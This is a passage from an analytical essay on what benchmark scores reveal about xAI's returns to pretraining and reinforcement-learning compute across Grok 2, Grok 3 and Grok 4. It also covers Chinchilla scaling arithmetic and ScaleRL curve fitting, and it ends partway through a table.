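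- Solve for N and D. N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), or C^0.45, and D grows as C^0.55.
- Both parts of the reducible loss then fall as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), or about C^−0.15.

Ten times more compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by 30 percent, and 15 times more cuts it by 34 percent.

These percentages are less certain than they look. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original formula fitted them poorly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents for publication made the fit worse. With the paper's own exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, the reducible loss falls as C^−0.18, a cut of 34 to 38 percent. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula becomes less accurate the further it extrapolates. Applying it to Grok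 3 is a long extrapolation, because Grok 3 used roughly 500 times as much compute as Chinchilla.

The calculation also assumes that xAI split its compute optimally for both models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists several well-known models whose developers did not. A different split would matter less than one might expect. If xAI had started from the optimal split and used ten times the compute to train a model of the same size on more text, the reducible loss would still have fallen by 26 percent.

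### From loss to test scores

The 30 percent cut applies only to the reducible part of the loss, which is small. For a compute-optimal model with Grok 2's estimated 3e25 FLOP, the formula gives a loss of 1.82, of which 0.13 is reducible. Ten times the compute lowers the total by about 2 percent, to 1.78. The model's typical probability for the correct next token (the geometric mean) rises from 16.2 to 16.8 percent.

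Such a small change can still matter on a test. The loss averages over every token, including those that any decent model predicts well, while an exam question may depend on a single rare fact or step of algebra that barely affects the average. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an older model that used the same compute but split it less well between model size and training data. The formula gives Chinchilla a total loss only 3 percent lower than Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored over 7 points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

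There is no general rule for converting between loss and test scores. Scores can't exceed 100 percent, guessing sets a minimum on multiple-choice tests, and training after pretraining can raise a score without making the model better at predicting ordinary text. xAI hasn't published the loss of either model, so outsiders have only the test scores and can't check the formula itself.

### Grok 2 beside Grok 3

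xAI's *Grok-2 Beta Release* and the Grok 3 announcement have three tests in common. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and MMMU asks about images. The table gives Grok 3's scores without reasoning and adds Grok 1.5, the model before Grok 2. The last two columns show what share of the older model's errors the newer one eliminated, which is a fairer measure than points when scores are already high.

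| Test | Grok 1.5 | Grok 2 | Grok 3 | Errors cut, 1.5 to 2 | Errors cut, 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 35.9% | 56.0% | 75.4% | 31% | 44% |
| MMMU | 53.6% | 66.1% | 73.2% | 27% | 21% |
| MMLU-Pro | 51.0% | 75.5% | 79.9% | 50% | 18% |

The two announcements probably used the same questions, since GPT-4o has identical scores in both tables. Progress sped up on GPQA, where Grok 3 gained 19 points, but slowed sharply on MMLU-Pro, where it gained only 4. These results therefore don't show whether xAI was getting less improvement from its compute than before. xAI also hasn't said how much compute Grok 1.5 used.

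None of these results supports Musk's claim at the launch that Grok 3 was "an order of magnitude more capable than Grok 2", at least if that means a tenth as many errors. On GPQA, Grok 3 made a little over half as many errors as Grok 2.

SimpleQA, a test made up of short factual questions, should be a good measure of what a model learns in pretraining. Grok 3 scored 43.6 percent, but xAI gave no score for Grok 2. The closest available comparison is with Grok 3 mini, a smaller model from the same launch. It scored 21.7 percent on SimpleQA, half as much as Grok 3, but 78.9 percent on MMLU-Pro, within a point of Grok 3. xAI recommended the smaller model for technical tasks that need less world knowledge. This suggests that a larger model retains more facts and that MMLU-Pro scores barely reflect the difference. But xAI hasn't disclosed how it trained the mini version, so the comparison doesn't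 measure returns to compute.

### Independent scores

Epoch AI has also tested Grok 3, and its *Grok 3* compares the model with a December 2024 version of Grok 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Epoch AI runs the first three tests in the table itself and takes the other results from outside evaluators. GPQA Diamond is the hardest part of GPQA, MATH Level 5 contains difficult competition problems, and the OTIS Mock AIME is a practice paper for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for secondary-school students. SimpleBench tests everyday reasoning with trick questions, and WeirdML sets unusual machine-learning tasks.

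| Test | Grok 2 (December 2024) | Grok 3 | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 54% | 68% | 69% |
| MATH Level 5 | 64% | 89% | 79% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 12% | 56% | 38% |
| SimpleBench | 23% | 36% | 35% |
| WeirdML | 22% | 37% | 39% |

Grok 3 also scored much higher than Grok 2 in Epoch AI's tests, but its gain on GPQA, a set of science questions, was 14 points rather than the 19 in xAI's results. Epoch AI's GPQA score was 7 points below xAI's for Grok 3 and 2 points below for Grok 2. The difference could be due to different prompts, a different version of Grok 3 (Epoch AI dates the one it tested to April 2025), or xAI choosing its best result.

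Grok 3 improved on Grok 2 far more in mathematics than in anything else. It solved nearly five times as many Mock AIME problems, while its scores on SimpleBench and WeirdML were each about 15 points higher. Grok 3 scored only 6 percent on ARC-AGI-1, which tests whether a solver can infer the rule behind a visual puzzle from a few examples.

GPT-4.5 is a useful comparison because OpenAI also trained it with far more compute than GPT-4. On Epoch AI's combined index of many tests, Grok 2 scores 130, GPT-4.5 136 and Grok 3 138. Two companies with different data and methods got similar results from very large pretraining runs, which modestly supports the idea that scale contributed to those results. Neither result is impressive now. Epoch AI ranked Grok 3 sixth of the 102 models it tracked at release and now ranks it 138th of 248. The best score on ARC-AGI-1 is 99 percent.

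### The launch table and the Arena

At the launch, xAI compared Grok 3 without reasoning with four rivals. LiveCodeBench, which appears here for the first time, tests programming.

| Test | Grok 3 | Gemini 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.2% | not given | 39.2% | 9.3% | 16.0% |
| GPQA | 75.4% | 64.7% | 59.1% | 53.6% | 65.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.0% | 36.0% | 33.1% | 32.3% | 40.2% |
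| MMLU-Pro | 79.9% | 79.1% | 75.9% | 72.6% | 78.0% |
| SimpleQA | 43.6% | 44.3% | 24.9% | 38.2% | 28.4% |
| MMMU | 73.2% | 72.7% | not given | 69.1% | 70.4% |

Grok 3 beat the best of these rivals by 10 to 17 points in mathematics, science and programming. It led by less than a point on MMLU-Pro and MMMU, and came just behind Gemini on SimpleQA. If its larger pretraining had mainly given it more knowledge, it should have pulled ahead on SimpleQA. Its large leads were in subjects where developers can also raise scores through later training, because a program can check the answers.

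The other headline result was Grok 3's score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. An early version scored 1,402 and, Buntz reports, was the first model to reach 1,400. Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, put its lead over the next model at about 20 points, which it equated with winning 51 percent of direct comparisons. The standard rating formula gives 53 percent, still a very small advantage. Lambert also noted that the site favours models that rarely refuse requests, and that Gemini 2.0 Pro had topped every category a few weeks earlier. The score shows that people liked Grok 3's answers, but the tone and format they liked come mostly from training after pretraining.

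### The 64 attempts

The most disputed number from the launch is the 93.3 percent that xAI reported for the reasoning version on AIME 2025, a contest held only days before. xAI used a method called cons@64, in which the model attempts each problem 64 times and its most frequent answer counts. This helps a great deal in mathematics, because correct attempts all reach the same answer while wrong attempts tend to reach different ones. Suppose a model gets the correct answer in 25 of 64 attempts and gives dozens of different wrong answers in the rest. It would succeed 39 percent of the time on a single attempt but get full credit under cons@64.

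According to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*, an OpenAI employee objected to comparisons of this score with the 86.6 percent that OpenAI's o3-mini achieved at its "high" setting with one attempt per problem. With one attempt, Grok 3 scored 77.3 percent, behind o3-mini. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that his company had only copied OpenAI's way of presenting results. OpenAI had used cons@64 to show that o3-mini with one attempt could beat its older model, o1, with 64, whereas xAI gave the extra attempts to the model it was promoting.

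Others in the argument pointed out that even single attempts are comparable only if the models use similar amounts of compute on them. A reasoning model can write a few hundred tokens or many thousands before answering, and xAI didn't say how many Grok 3 wrote.

Neither figure is useful for judging pretraining. The 16-point gain from 77.3 to 93.3 came from running the same model more times, and the 77.3 already includes the effects of reinforcement learning and of long reasoning before each answer. Grok 3 mini scored 82 percent on one attempt, higher than the full model, although it should have scored lower if the size of the pretraining run had determined these results.

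### What else changed between the two models

Turning off Grok 3's reasoning removes the test-time compute, but the model still differs from Grok 2 in more than scale. Outsiders can identify the other likely differences but can't measure them.

The training data almost certainly changed. Musk said that xAI had used synthetic data, meaning text written by AI models, and that Grok 3 could find and remove incorrect data. Cleaner text, or more worked solutions to mathematical problems, could raise scores without any increase in compute. xAI may also have changed the architecture, for example by activating a different share of the parameters for each token.

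Training after pretraining is the most serious complication. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that xAI's reinforcement learning used mainly mathematics and coding problems, the subjects where Grok 3 improved most and had its largest leads over rivals. xAI describes the ordinary scores as those of Grok 3 "with reasoning turned off". If that means the same parameters with a different setting, reinforcement learning could have improved these scores too. If xAI kept a separate version without reinforcement learning, it could still have trained that version on solutions written by the reasoning model. The Mock AIME result is hard to explain by scale alone, because the same increase in compute improved the SimpleBench score so little.

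Musk said that Grok 3's base model, before any fine-tuning, was already better than Grok 2. Since Grok 2 had been through its later training, this would be strong evidence that the larger pretraining run itself improved the model. But xAI released no scores for the base model.

The later training may also have held Grok 3 back, because xAI had only six weeks for it before the launch. If the rush left abilities from pretraining unused, the launch scores understate the gains from the extra compute.

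Finally, some test questions may have been in the training data. Contestants sat AIME 2024 about a year before pretraining ended, and people discuss its problems and solutions online. GPQA and MMLU-Pro were also public. No one has shown that this happened with Grok 3, and the same risk applies to Grok 2 and rival models, but there was more time for any given question to get into a newer model's training data. AIME 2025 would have been the best check because it came too late for the pretraining run, but xAI published AIME 2025 results only for the reasoning models.

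### Continued or diminishing returns

Even so, many people treated the launch as a test of scaling. *Go Grok Yourself*, a round-up of reactions on LessWrong, quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI. He took the early scores to mean that using ten times more compute in pretraining still gave a steady improvement, and said there was "some juice still in pre-training, though at great cost". He saw no sign of a major new technique, and the round-up likewise concluded that xAI probably wasn't doing much special beyond building at scale. If they were right, most of the improvement came from compute. But a secret technique is difficult to rule out, and Mollick thought the rushed later training made it impossible to know the model's limits.

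The Algorithmic Bridge's *Grok 3*, by Alberto Romero, went further and called the model perhaps the clearest victory yet for the "bitter lesson", the view that methods able to use more computing power eventually beat clever design. Romero conceded that he didn't know whether xAI had changed the architecture, and his own history of the period weakens his case. He wrote that simply making models larger had begun to yield diminishing returns in 2024, and that the shift towards reinforcement learning and longer reasoning had helped xAI catch up. Grok 3 isn't clear proof of the value of scale if a cheaper new method arrived at the same time.

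Lambert was more careful in Interconnects. He thought the simplest explanation was that scaling had helped, but that other techniques might account for most of the performance. He compared Grok 3 to Nvidia's Nemotron 340B, which had beaten the much smaller Llama 3 70B but found few users because the improvement didn't justify the cost.

On the other side, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI field, cited Grok 3 as evidence that pure scaling had failed (*The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, 2025). He argued that the model was still unreliable in familiar ways despite using 15 times Grok 2's compute. In his own trials, Grok 3 invented an earthquake in Montana and couldn't correctly label the parts of a bicycle. He also cited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had seen the model make mistakes in basic mathematics and spelling.

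Karpathy's full review, reproduced in the LessWrong round-up, was much more favourable. In his tests, Grok 3 answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.9 and miscounted the letters in a word, but it got both right when he turned on reasoning. He placed the model with reasoning close to OpenAI's best available model. These results support Marcus's point that pretraining alone hadn't fixed such errors, but they are also evidence against any suggestion that the whole approach had stalled.

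Marcus was also answering a different question, whether scaling had produced artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human abilities. It plainly hadn't, but a model can fall far short of that and still improve as much as the formula predicts. To show that returns were disappointing, he would have needed to compare Grok 3's errors with Grok 2's. Grok 3 made fewer errors on every test that outsiders can compare.

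The disagreement is partly about wording, because Mollick's steady improvement per tenfold increase in compute and Marcus's shrinking return on investment could both describe the Chinchilla curve. The formula predicts diminishing returns. From Grok 2's level, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.039, and the next lowers it by only 0.027 while requiring ten times as much additional compute. A model that improved much less than this would contradict the formula. Grok 3's scores show no sign of such a shortfall, though an unknown part of its improvement came from the other changes.

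## What Grok 4's test results show about more reinforcement learning

Comparing Grok 4 with the reasoning version of Grok 3 could isolate the effect of reinforcement learning better than most comparisons do. xAI's launch slide showed the same amount of pretraining for both models, and xAI charged the same price per token for both. A larger model costs more to run, so equal prices suggest a similar size. xAI may have built both on the same pretrained base and changed mainly the later training.

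xAI hasn't confirmed this, and Musk's remark that Grok 4 used version 6 of the company's foundation model may count against it. Even with a shared base, more than the amount of reinforcement learning changed. xAI also widened the training problems from mathematics and coding to many other fields, and taught Grok 4 to use tools.

Grok 3 and Grok 4 are hard to compare because few tests have scores for both under the same conditions. On the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, Grok 3 with reasoning scored 77.3 percent with one attempt per problem. xAI advertised a score of 100 percent for Grok 4, but that came from a version with several parallel attempts and a Python interpreter, so the two scores aren't comparable.

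### Results at the launch

xAI made most of two results. One was 15.9 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, wrote when it came out that at least two people had solved every puzzle, while language models without reasoning scored zero (Willison (2025) reproduces the statement). The previous best was 8.6 percent, by Claude Opus 4.

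The other score was Grok 4 Heavy's 50.7 percent on the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reports that nearly 1,000 experts wrote the exam's 2,500 questions, which cover more than 100 disciplines and include images. Grok 4 Heavy runs several copies of the model at once. At xAI's launch event, Musk compared the copies to a study group because they work independently, then share what they found and agree on an answer. He said this was better than a majority vote because often only one copy spots the trick.

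Heavy also scored 61.9 percent on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest of six proofs.

In Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Grok 4 finished with an average net worth of $4,694 and 4,569 units sold, compared with $2,077 and 1,412 units for Claude Opus 4 and $844 and 344 units for humans. xAI averaged five runs and didn't say how much they varied, so one or two lucky runs could explain much of the lead. The newsletter *The Memo* (2025) reported that the model in the livestream's chart was labeled with the launch date, which suggests that the result was ready only at the last moment.

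None of these scores is still close to the best. Models passed 90 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026, and Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* lists Claude Mythos Preview at 64.7 percent on the full exam.

### Training, tools and parallel attempts

The Humanity's Last Exam results are the most useful of these, because xAI published scores for several settings. The table shows how the score rises from what Grok 4 gets on its own to the advertised 50.7 percent.

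| Setting | Score | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 alone, all questions | 25.4% | |
| With Python and web search | 38.6% | 13.2 points |
| Grok 4 Heavy, with the same tools | 44.4% | 5.8 points |
| Grok 4 Heavy, text-only questions | 50.7% | 6.3 points |

Half of the 50.7 percent therefore doesn't reflect how well the model answers unaided. The last step, from 44.4 to 50.7 percent, comes only from removing the questions with images. Grok 4 Heavy got about 1,094 of the 2,158 text-only questions right (50.7 percent) and about 1,110 of the full 2,500 (44.4 percent). If both scores come from the same run, it answered only about 16 of the 342 image questions correctly, or 5 percent.

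Some accounts confuse scores with and without tools. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that Grok 4 Heavy scored 44.4 percent without tools, but xAI's chart labels that score as with tools. *Grok 4 Various Things*, a review on LessWrong, contrasts the same 44.4 percent with the 24 percent that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured. But 24 percent is close to what xAI reported for Grok 4 without tools, so it supports xAI's figure if Artificial Analysis also tested the model without tools.

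The gain from training is the difference between Grok 4's 25.4 percent and the score Grok 3 with reasoning would have gotten in the same setting, which xAI didn't publish. Buntz reports from the launch that earlier models had scored in single digits. If Grok 3 with reasoning was one of them, the new training added between 15 and 25 points. That would be a large gain, but "single digits" probably describes older models without reasoning. The leading reasoning models of the time scored much higher, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 21.6 percent without tools and OpenAI's o3 at 21 percent. If Grok 3 with reasoning would have scored 15 percent, training added only about 10 points.

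Grok 4's lead over these rivals was also modest until it could use tools. It was 3.8 points ahead of Gemini without tools and 11.7 points ahead with them. Tools raised Grok 4's score by 13.2 points, compared with 5.3 for Gemini and 3.9 for o3. xAI used reinforcement learning to teach Grok 4 when to search and when to run code, so part of that 13.2-point gain also came from training, and the no-tools score understates what the extra training achieved.

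Grok 4 may also have scored higher with tools because it could look up answers instead of working them out. Zoom AI warns that search engines have indexed copies of the exam and articles that discuss its questions. Its leaderboard marks systems whose developers mention filtering out such pages, and Grok 4 has no mark. xAI may still have filtered them, but the uncertainty makes the score for the tools step the hardest of the four to interpret.

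The parallel step raised the score by 5.8 points using only test-time compute, without further training. xAI hasn't disclosed how much computation the step requires. A subscription that included Heavy cost $300 a month, compared with $30 for ordinary Grok 4.

### A training curve without numbers

xAI's announcement also has a chart titled "Performance over training", which plots accuracy on the text-only questions against compute. It has separate labels for results without tools, with tools, and with extra test-time compute. The company says that the run "saw smooth performance gains" while using over ten times more compute than before.

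Of everything xAI has published about Grok 4, this chart comes closest to direct evidence about returns to reinforcement learning. It shows one model at successive points in a single training run, so the base model, data and method stay much the same, whereas these can all differ between finished models. However, the chart's compute axis has no numbers.

Without numbers on the compute axis, nobody can calculate how much accuracy improved for a given increase in compute. Suppose a curve climbs from 10 to 25 percent. The same curve could show a gain of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute if the axis covers a tenfold increase, or 7.5 points if it covers a hundredfold increase. In the second case, the next 15 points would require another hundredfold increase at that rate.

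The type of scale matters just as much. A straight line on an ordinary axis, where equal distances mean equal amounts of compute, would mean that returns weren't diminishing. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances mean equal multiplications of compute, it would mean that each additional point required a fixed percentage more compute than the last (about 17 percent more, at 15 points per tenfold increase). Researchers usually plot compute logarithmically, and xAI probably did too, but the chart doesn't indicate this. It also doesn't mark where Grok 3's reinforcement learning stopped, so readers can't separate the gain from the new tenfold increase from the earlier gains.

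So the chart supports the weak claim that accuracy was still rising as xAI trained for longer, but it doesn't show how fast. This is useful to know because reinforcement learning can also stall or make a model worse.

### ARC Prize's puzzles

ARC Prize ran its own tests of Grok 4 on a "semi-private" set of puzzles, which it doesn't publish but which pass through the servers of the companies whose models it tests. The table compares its results for Grok 4 and GPT-5, reported in The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, with earlier ones from ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*. Costs are per puzzle.

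| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, no reasoning | 5.5% | $0.009 | 0.0% | $0.14 |
| Grok 3 mini, low reasoning | 16.5% | $0.010 | 0.4% | $0.013 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.7% | $1.25 | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| o3 (high) | 60.8% | $0.50 | 6.5% | $0.83 |
| Grok 4 | about 68% | about $1 | about 16% | $2 to $4 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 65.7% | $0.51 | 9.9% | $0.73 |

Grok 4's result on ARC-AGI-2 is real, and it is the strongest independent evidence that xAI had made an improvement that other models lacked. A tester quoted in *Grok 4 Various Things* said that scores below 10 percent on the test are noisy, and that Grok 4 was the first model to score clearly above that range.

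The jump from 0 to 16 percent doesn't show how much Grok 4 gained from additional training. The comparison leaves out the full Grok 3 with reasoning, so the jump includes the whole effect of reasoning as well as the effect of training it further. The costs show how much answering with reasoning differs from answering without it. Grok 3 and Grok 4 have the same price per token, yet Grok 4 cost about 100 times as much per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1. At $15 per million output tokens, Grok 4's cost of about a dollar per puzzle covers at most 67,000 tokens, while Grok 3's cost of less than a cent covers about 600.

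Models learn to use long reasoning well partly through reinforcement learning, so it would be wrong to subtract all of this. But ARC Prize argues that developers can raise accuracy by letting a model think for longer, and that a score means little without its cost. Grok 4 looks less impressive once cost is considered. It beat GPT-5 by 6 points on ARC-AGI-2 but cost three to five times as much. On ARC-AGI-1, the two scored nearly the same, and Grok 4 cost twice as much.

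*Grok 4 Various Things* also raises the suspicion that xAI trained the model with this test in mind, though presumably not on the hidden puzzles. Its reason is that the score was too good for a model that otherwise performed like its rivals. Training for the test would have been easy, because ARC Prize publishes practice puzzles whose answers a program can check, which makes them ideal for reinforcement learning. There is no direct evidence that xAI used them. If it did, the score would show that reinforcement learning improves a model on the kind of puzzle it practises, which is less interesting than a general gain in reasoning.

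### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tests models on practical work, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50 percent chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. METR also publishes an 80 percent horizon, which is always shorter.

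These were its estimates in the summer of 2025:

| Model | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 1 hour 50 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |

Grok 4 briefly held the record for the longest METR time horizon at a 50 percent success rate, 20 percent longer than o3's. At an 80 percent success rate, its horizon was shorter than o3's. This suggests that Grok 4 sometimes completed long tasks but was less reliable than o3 on short ones. However, the differences are small given the wide margins of error in METR's estimates.

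A record horizon by itself is weak evidence, because horizons were lengthening quickly anyway. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2023 at 165 days on the older set of tasks, which was used for these three estimates. At that pace, Grok 4, released 84 days after o3, should have reached about 2 hours 11 minutes, but it fell 21 minutes short. GPT-5, released a month later, was 11 minutes short of the expected 2 hours 28 minutes, so o3 may have been somewhat ahead of the trend. Either way, the largest reinforcement learning run that anyone had claimed didn't produce a visible jump. However, METR's record of updates has no entry for Grok 3, and if that model was far behind, xAI's own progress may have been much faster than the trend.

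METR has since moved to a larger set of tasks, so its newer figures aren't directly comparable with the ones in the table. Even on the larger set, it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

### Mathematics

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems should help most in mathematics. The most detailed outside study of Grok 4's mathematical ability is Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*. xAI paid for the study, but Epoch AI kept full editorial control, and the findings are not especially favorable to the model.

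Epoch AI combined problems from three contests for secondary-school students: AIME 2025, the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), and two years of the OTIS Mock AIME. Grok 4 scored 88 percent, against 85 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had shared the lead. The gain amounts to about three of the 105 problems. There was little room for a larger one, because models had already collectively solved all but four.

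Epoch AI attributes the gain to longer and more reliable calculation. For example, Grok 4 was the first model in independent testing to solve an HMMT problem that asks for the probability that a line through two random points in a hexagon crosses a pair of opposite sides. The official solution builds up from triangles and rectangles, but Grok 4 placed the hexagon on a coordinate grid and worked through a quadruple integral.

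xAI's higher scores on AIME and HMMT with Python deserve no weight. Contestants have to solve these problems by hand, and a computer makes some of them trivial. An AIME problem that no model had solved asks how many triples of whole numbers up to 729 have cubes that add up to a multiple of 2,187. A short program can try every triple. Without one, Grok 4 found the answer in 2 of 100 attempts.

FrontierMath is a better check because most of its problems, which run from advanced undergraduate work to research, are not public. Grok 4 scored 12 and 14 percent in two runs on the three easier tiers, behind o4-mini, which scored 19 percent according to *Grok 4 Various Things*. It did solve six problems that no other model tested by Epoch AI had solved. On the hardest tier it solved 1 problem of 48. Grok 3 had solved none, as Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced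 mathematics*, reported that month, and a difference of one problem can easily be luck. Heavy didn't change the picture much. When Epoch AI later tested it by hand for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, it came behind both GPT-5 Pro, with 13 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. (By March 2026 the best score was far higher: Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro.)

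Epoch AI concluded that xAI had got "a clear—but incremental—step forward" from much more reinforcement learning. That fairly describes where Grok 4 stood among its rivals, but it is weaker as a judgement of how much the extra training helped, because the three-point lead is over Gemini and o4-mini. Judging the extra training requires comparing Grok 4 with Grok 3, and none of these contests tested the two under matching conditions.

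### Proofs, and other tasks without a checkable answer

If reinforcement learning only made Grok 4 better at problems like the ones it practised, the extra compute produced a narrow improvement. Proofs written in ordinary language are a good test of this, because they need the same mathematical knowledge as the contests but a program can't easily check them.

Heavy's 61.9 percent on the USAMO, which seems to show that the training carried over, includes partial credit awarded by xAI's own graders. Each of the six proofs is worth 7 points, so 61.9 percent is 26 points out of 42. xAI told Epoch AI that Heavy reliably solved three problems, which makes 21 points, and sometimes earned 5 or 6 points on each of the two hardest. The remaining 5 points must have come from partial credit. Without partial credit, Heavy would have scored 50 percent. Google had reported 49.4 percent for Deep Think, which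 solved a medium-difficulty problem that Heavy also solved.

Epoch AI found gaps in both partial solutions. In one, Heavy made good use of an established piece of theory but took a step that is valid only for a finite number of points, when the problem has infinitely many. The other problem required a way to share out whole cupcakes, but Heavy proved only that fractions of them could be shared out. Epoch AI said it would be inclined to grade this second solution more harshly than xAI had.

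The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad gave a cleaner result, because it took place after Grok 4's release and the independent group MathArena had human graders mark the proofs without knowing which model wrote them. For each problem, Grok 4 wrote 32 answers and picked the best by comparing them in pairs. It scored 12 percent, and most of the 32 answers stated a result with no argument. xAI then supplied a short prompt that it had used in training. The prompt led to longer answers and raised the score to 21 percent, but no answer earned more than 3 points out of 7.

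One would expect this failure from a model rewarded for correct final answers, because such training doesn't penalise it for leaving out the reasoning and may even have taught it that the reasoning is unnecessary. This explanation is only a guess about Grok 4, and other models did badly too. But two mathematicians who tried Grok 4 for Epoch AI had a similar impression. Bartosz Naskręcki found its justifications "full of gaps" even when he pressed for detail. He and Greta Panova were much more impressed by its searches of the mathematical literature, a skill closer to the web browsing that xAI had trained.

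Vending-Bench and ARC-AGI-2 are the best evidence that Grok 4's gains extend beyond the kinds of problems it was trained on. Vending-Bench has a model run a simulated business over thousands of sales, which is unlike answering an exam question, and ARC-AGI-2's puzzles need almost no specialist knowledge. But outsiders don't know which problems xAI trained on after it expanded beyond mathematics and coding. A program can score both tests, so neither is clearly outside the range of problems xAI could have used.

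Grok 4 did no better than Grok 3 in a few informal tests that compared them directly. *Grok 4 Various Things* cites Yupp, a site where people tried the model on about 6,000 of their own requests. Grok 4 ranked 66th, below Grok 3. Yupp blamed Grok 4's slowness, but GPT-4.5 was also very slow and had the site's highest score ever. On a test of how often models make things up, Grok 4 did so 4.8 percent of the time, more often than Grok 3. Epoch AI found no difference on a trick question about loading 80 flagstones onto trucks, which most models get wrong. Grok 4 answered correctly 10 times out of 10, but Grok 3 with reasoning was already reliable. User ratings depend heavily on tone and speed, which xAI may have neglected, so they are poor evidence that Grok 4's reasoning failed to improve. They do suggest that whatever the extra reinforcement learning added was hard to notice in everyday use.

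## Experiments on how reinforcement learning responds to compute

xAI's chart of Grok 4's accuracy during reinforcement learning has no numbers on its compute axis. Other researchers have published such curves with the numbers, though for much smaller models. The most useful ones come from ScaleRL, a training method that Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, developed in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. They cite the leap from Grok 3 to Grok 4 as an example of how fast developers were increasing this kind of compute without a reliable way to predict what it would achieve.

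Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 1,000 held back for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each held-back problem 16 times, and the researchers recorded the share of correct attempts, or pass rate. Only the amount of compute changes within a run, whereas any two Grok models also differ in other ways.

### A curve with a ceiling

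The pass rates follow an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

pass rate = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent so far, in GPU-hours. R0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited training. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises around that midpoint.

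For the longest run, which lasted 100,000 GPU-hours, the fitted values are A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and Cmid = 10,909. Suppose the model started with a pass rate of 30 percent (an assumed figure). The formula then gives the pass rate at the end of the run:

- 10,909 ÷ 100,000 = 0.109
- 0.109^1.70 = 0.023
- 1 ÷ 1.023 = 0.977, so the model has made 97.7 percent of its possible gain
- 0.30 + 0.977 × (0.645 − 0.30) = 0.637, or 63.7 percent

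At 10,000 GPU-hours, the same calculation gives 46.0 percent, so the tenfold increase to 100,000 hours adds almost 18 points. Another tenfold increase, to a million hours, would add less than one point. A different starting rate would change these point gains, but the model would still make 46 percent of its total gain by 10,000 hours and 98 percent by 100,000.

Khatri and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the first 50,000 hours, and it closely predicted the rest. A power law, the kind of formula used for pretraining, did much worse. Fitted to nearly the same data, it predicted an eventual pass rate of 100 percent, while the real curve levelled off near 65 percent. However, the successful forecasts extended to only two or roughly three times the compute used for fitting, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

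### What raised the ceiling

The researchers first changed a basic training method one piece at a time. The largest reported gain came from using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the added precision reduces this mismatch. Changing the loss function, the rule that turns scores into parameter updates, also raised the ceiling considerably. Different ways of averaging and normalising the scores mostly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling.

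The researchers then started from the complete ScaleRL method and removed one component at a time. The ceilings stayed within about 0.02 of one another, which is the margin of error they estimated from three repeated runs. The runs differed mainly in speed. With the older loss function, for example, B fell from 2.01 to 1.77. Whether a choice raises the ceiling therefore depends on the rest of the method. The 32-bit fix matters a great deal in an unstable method and very little in a stable one, although it helped again when the researchers trained a larger model.

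Some changes did raise the ceiling of the complete method. The table gives the fitted values for several ScaleRL runs. The larger model is Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters.

| Run | Midpoint, GPU-hours | B | Ceiling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
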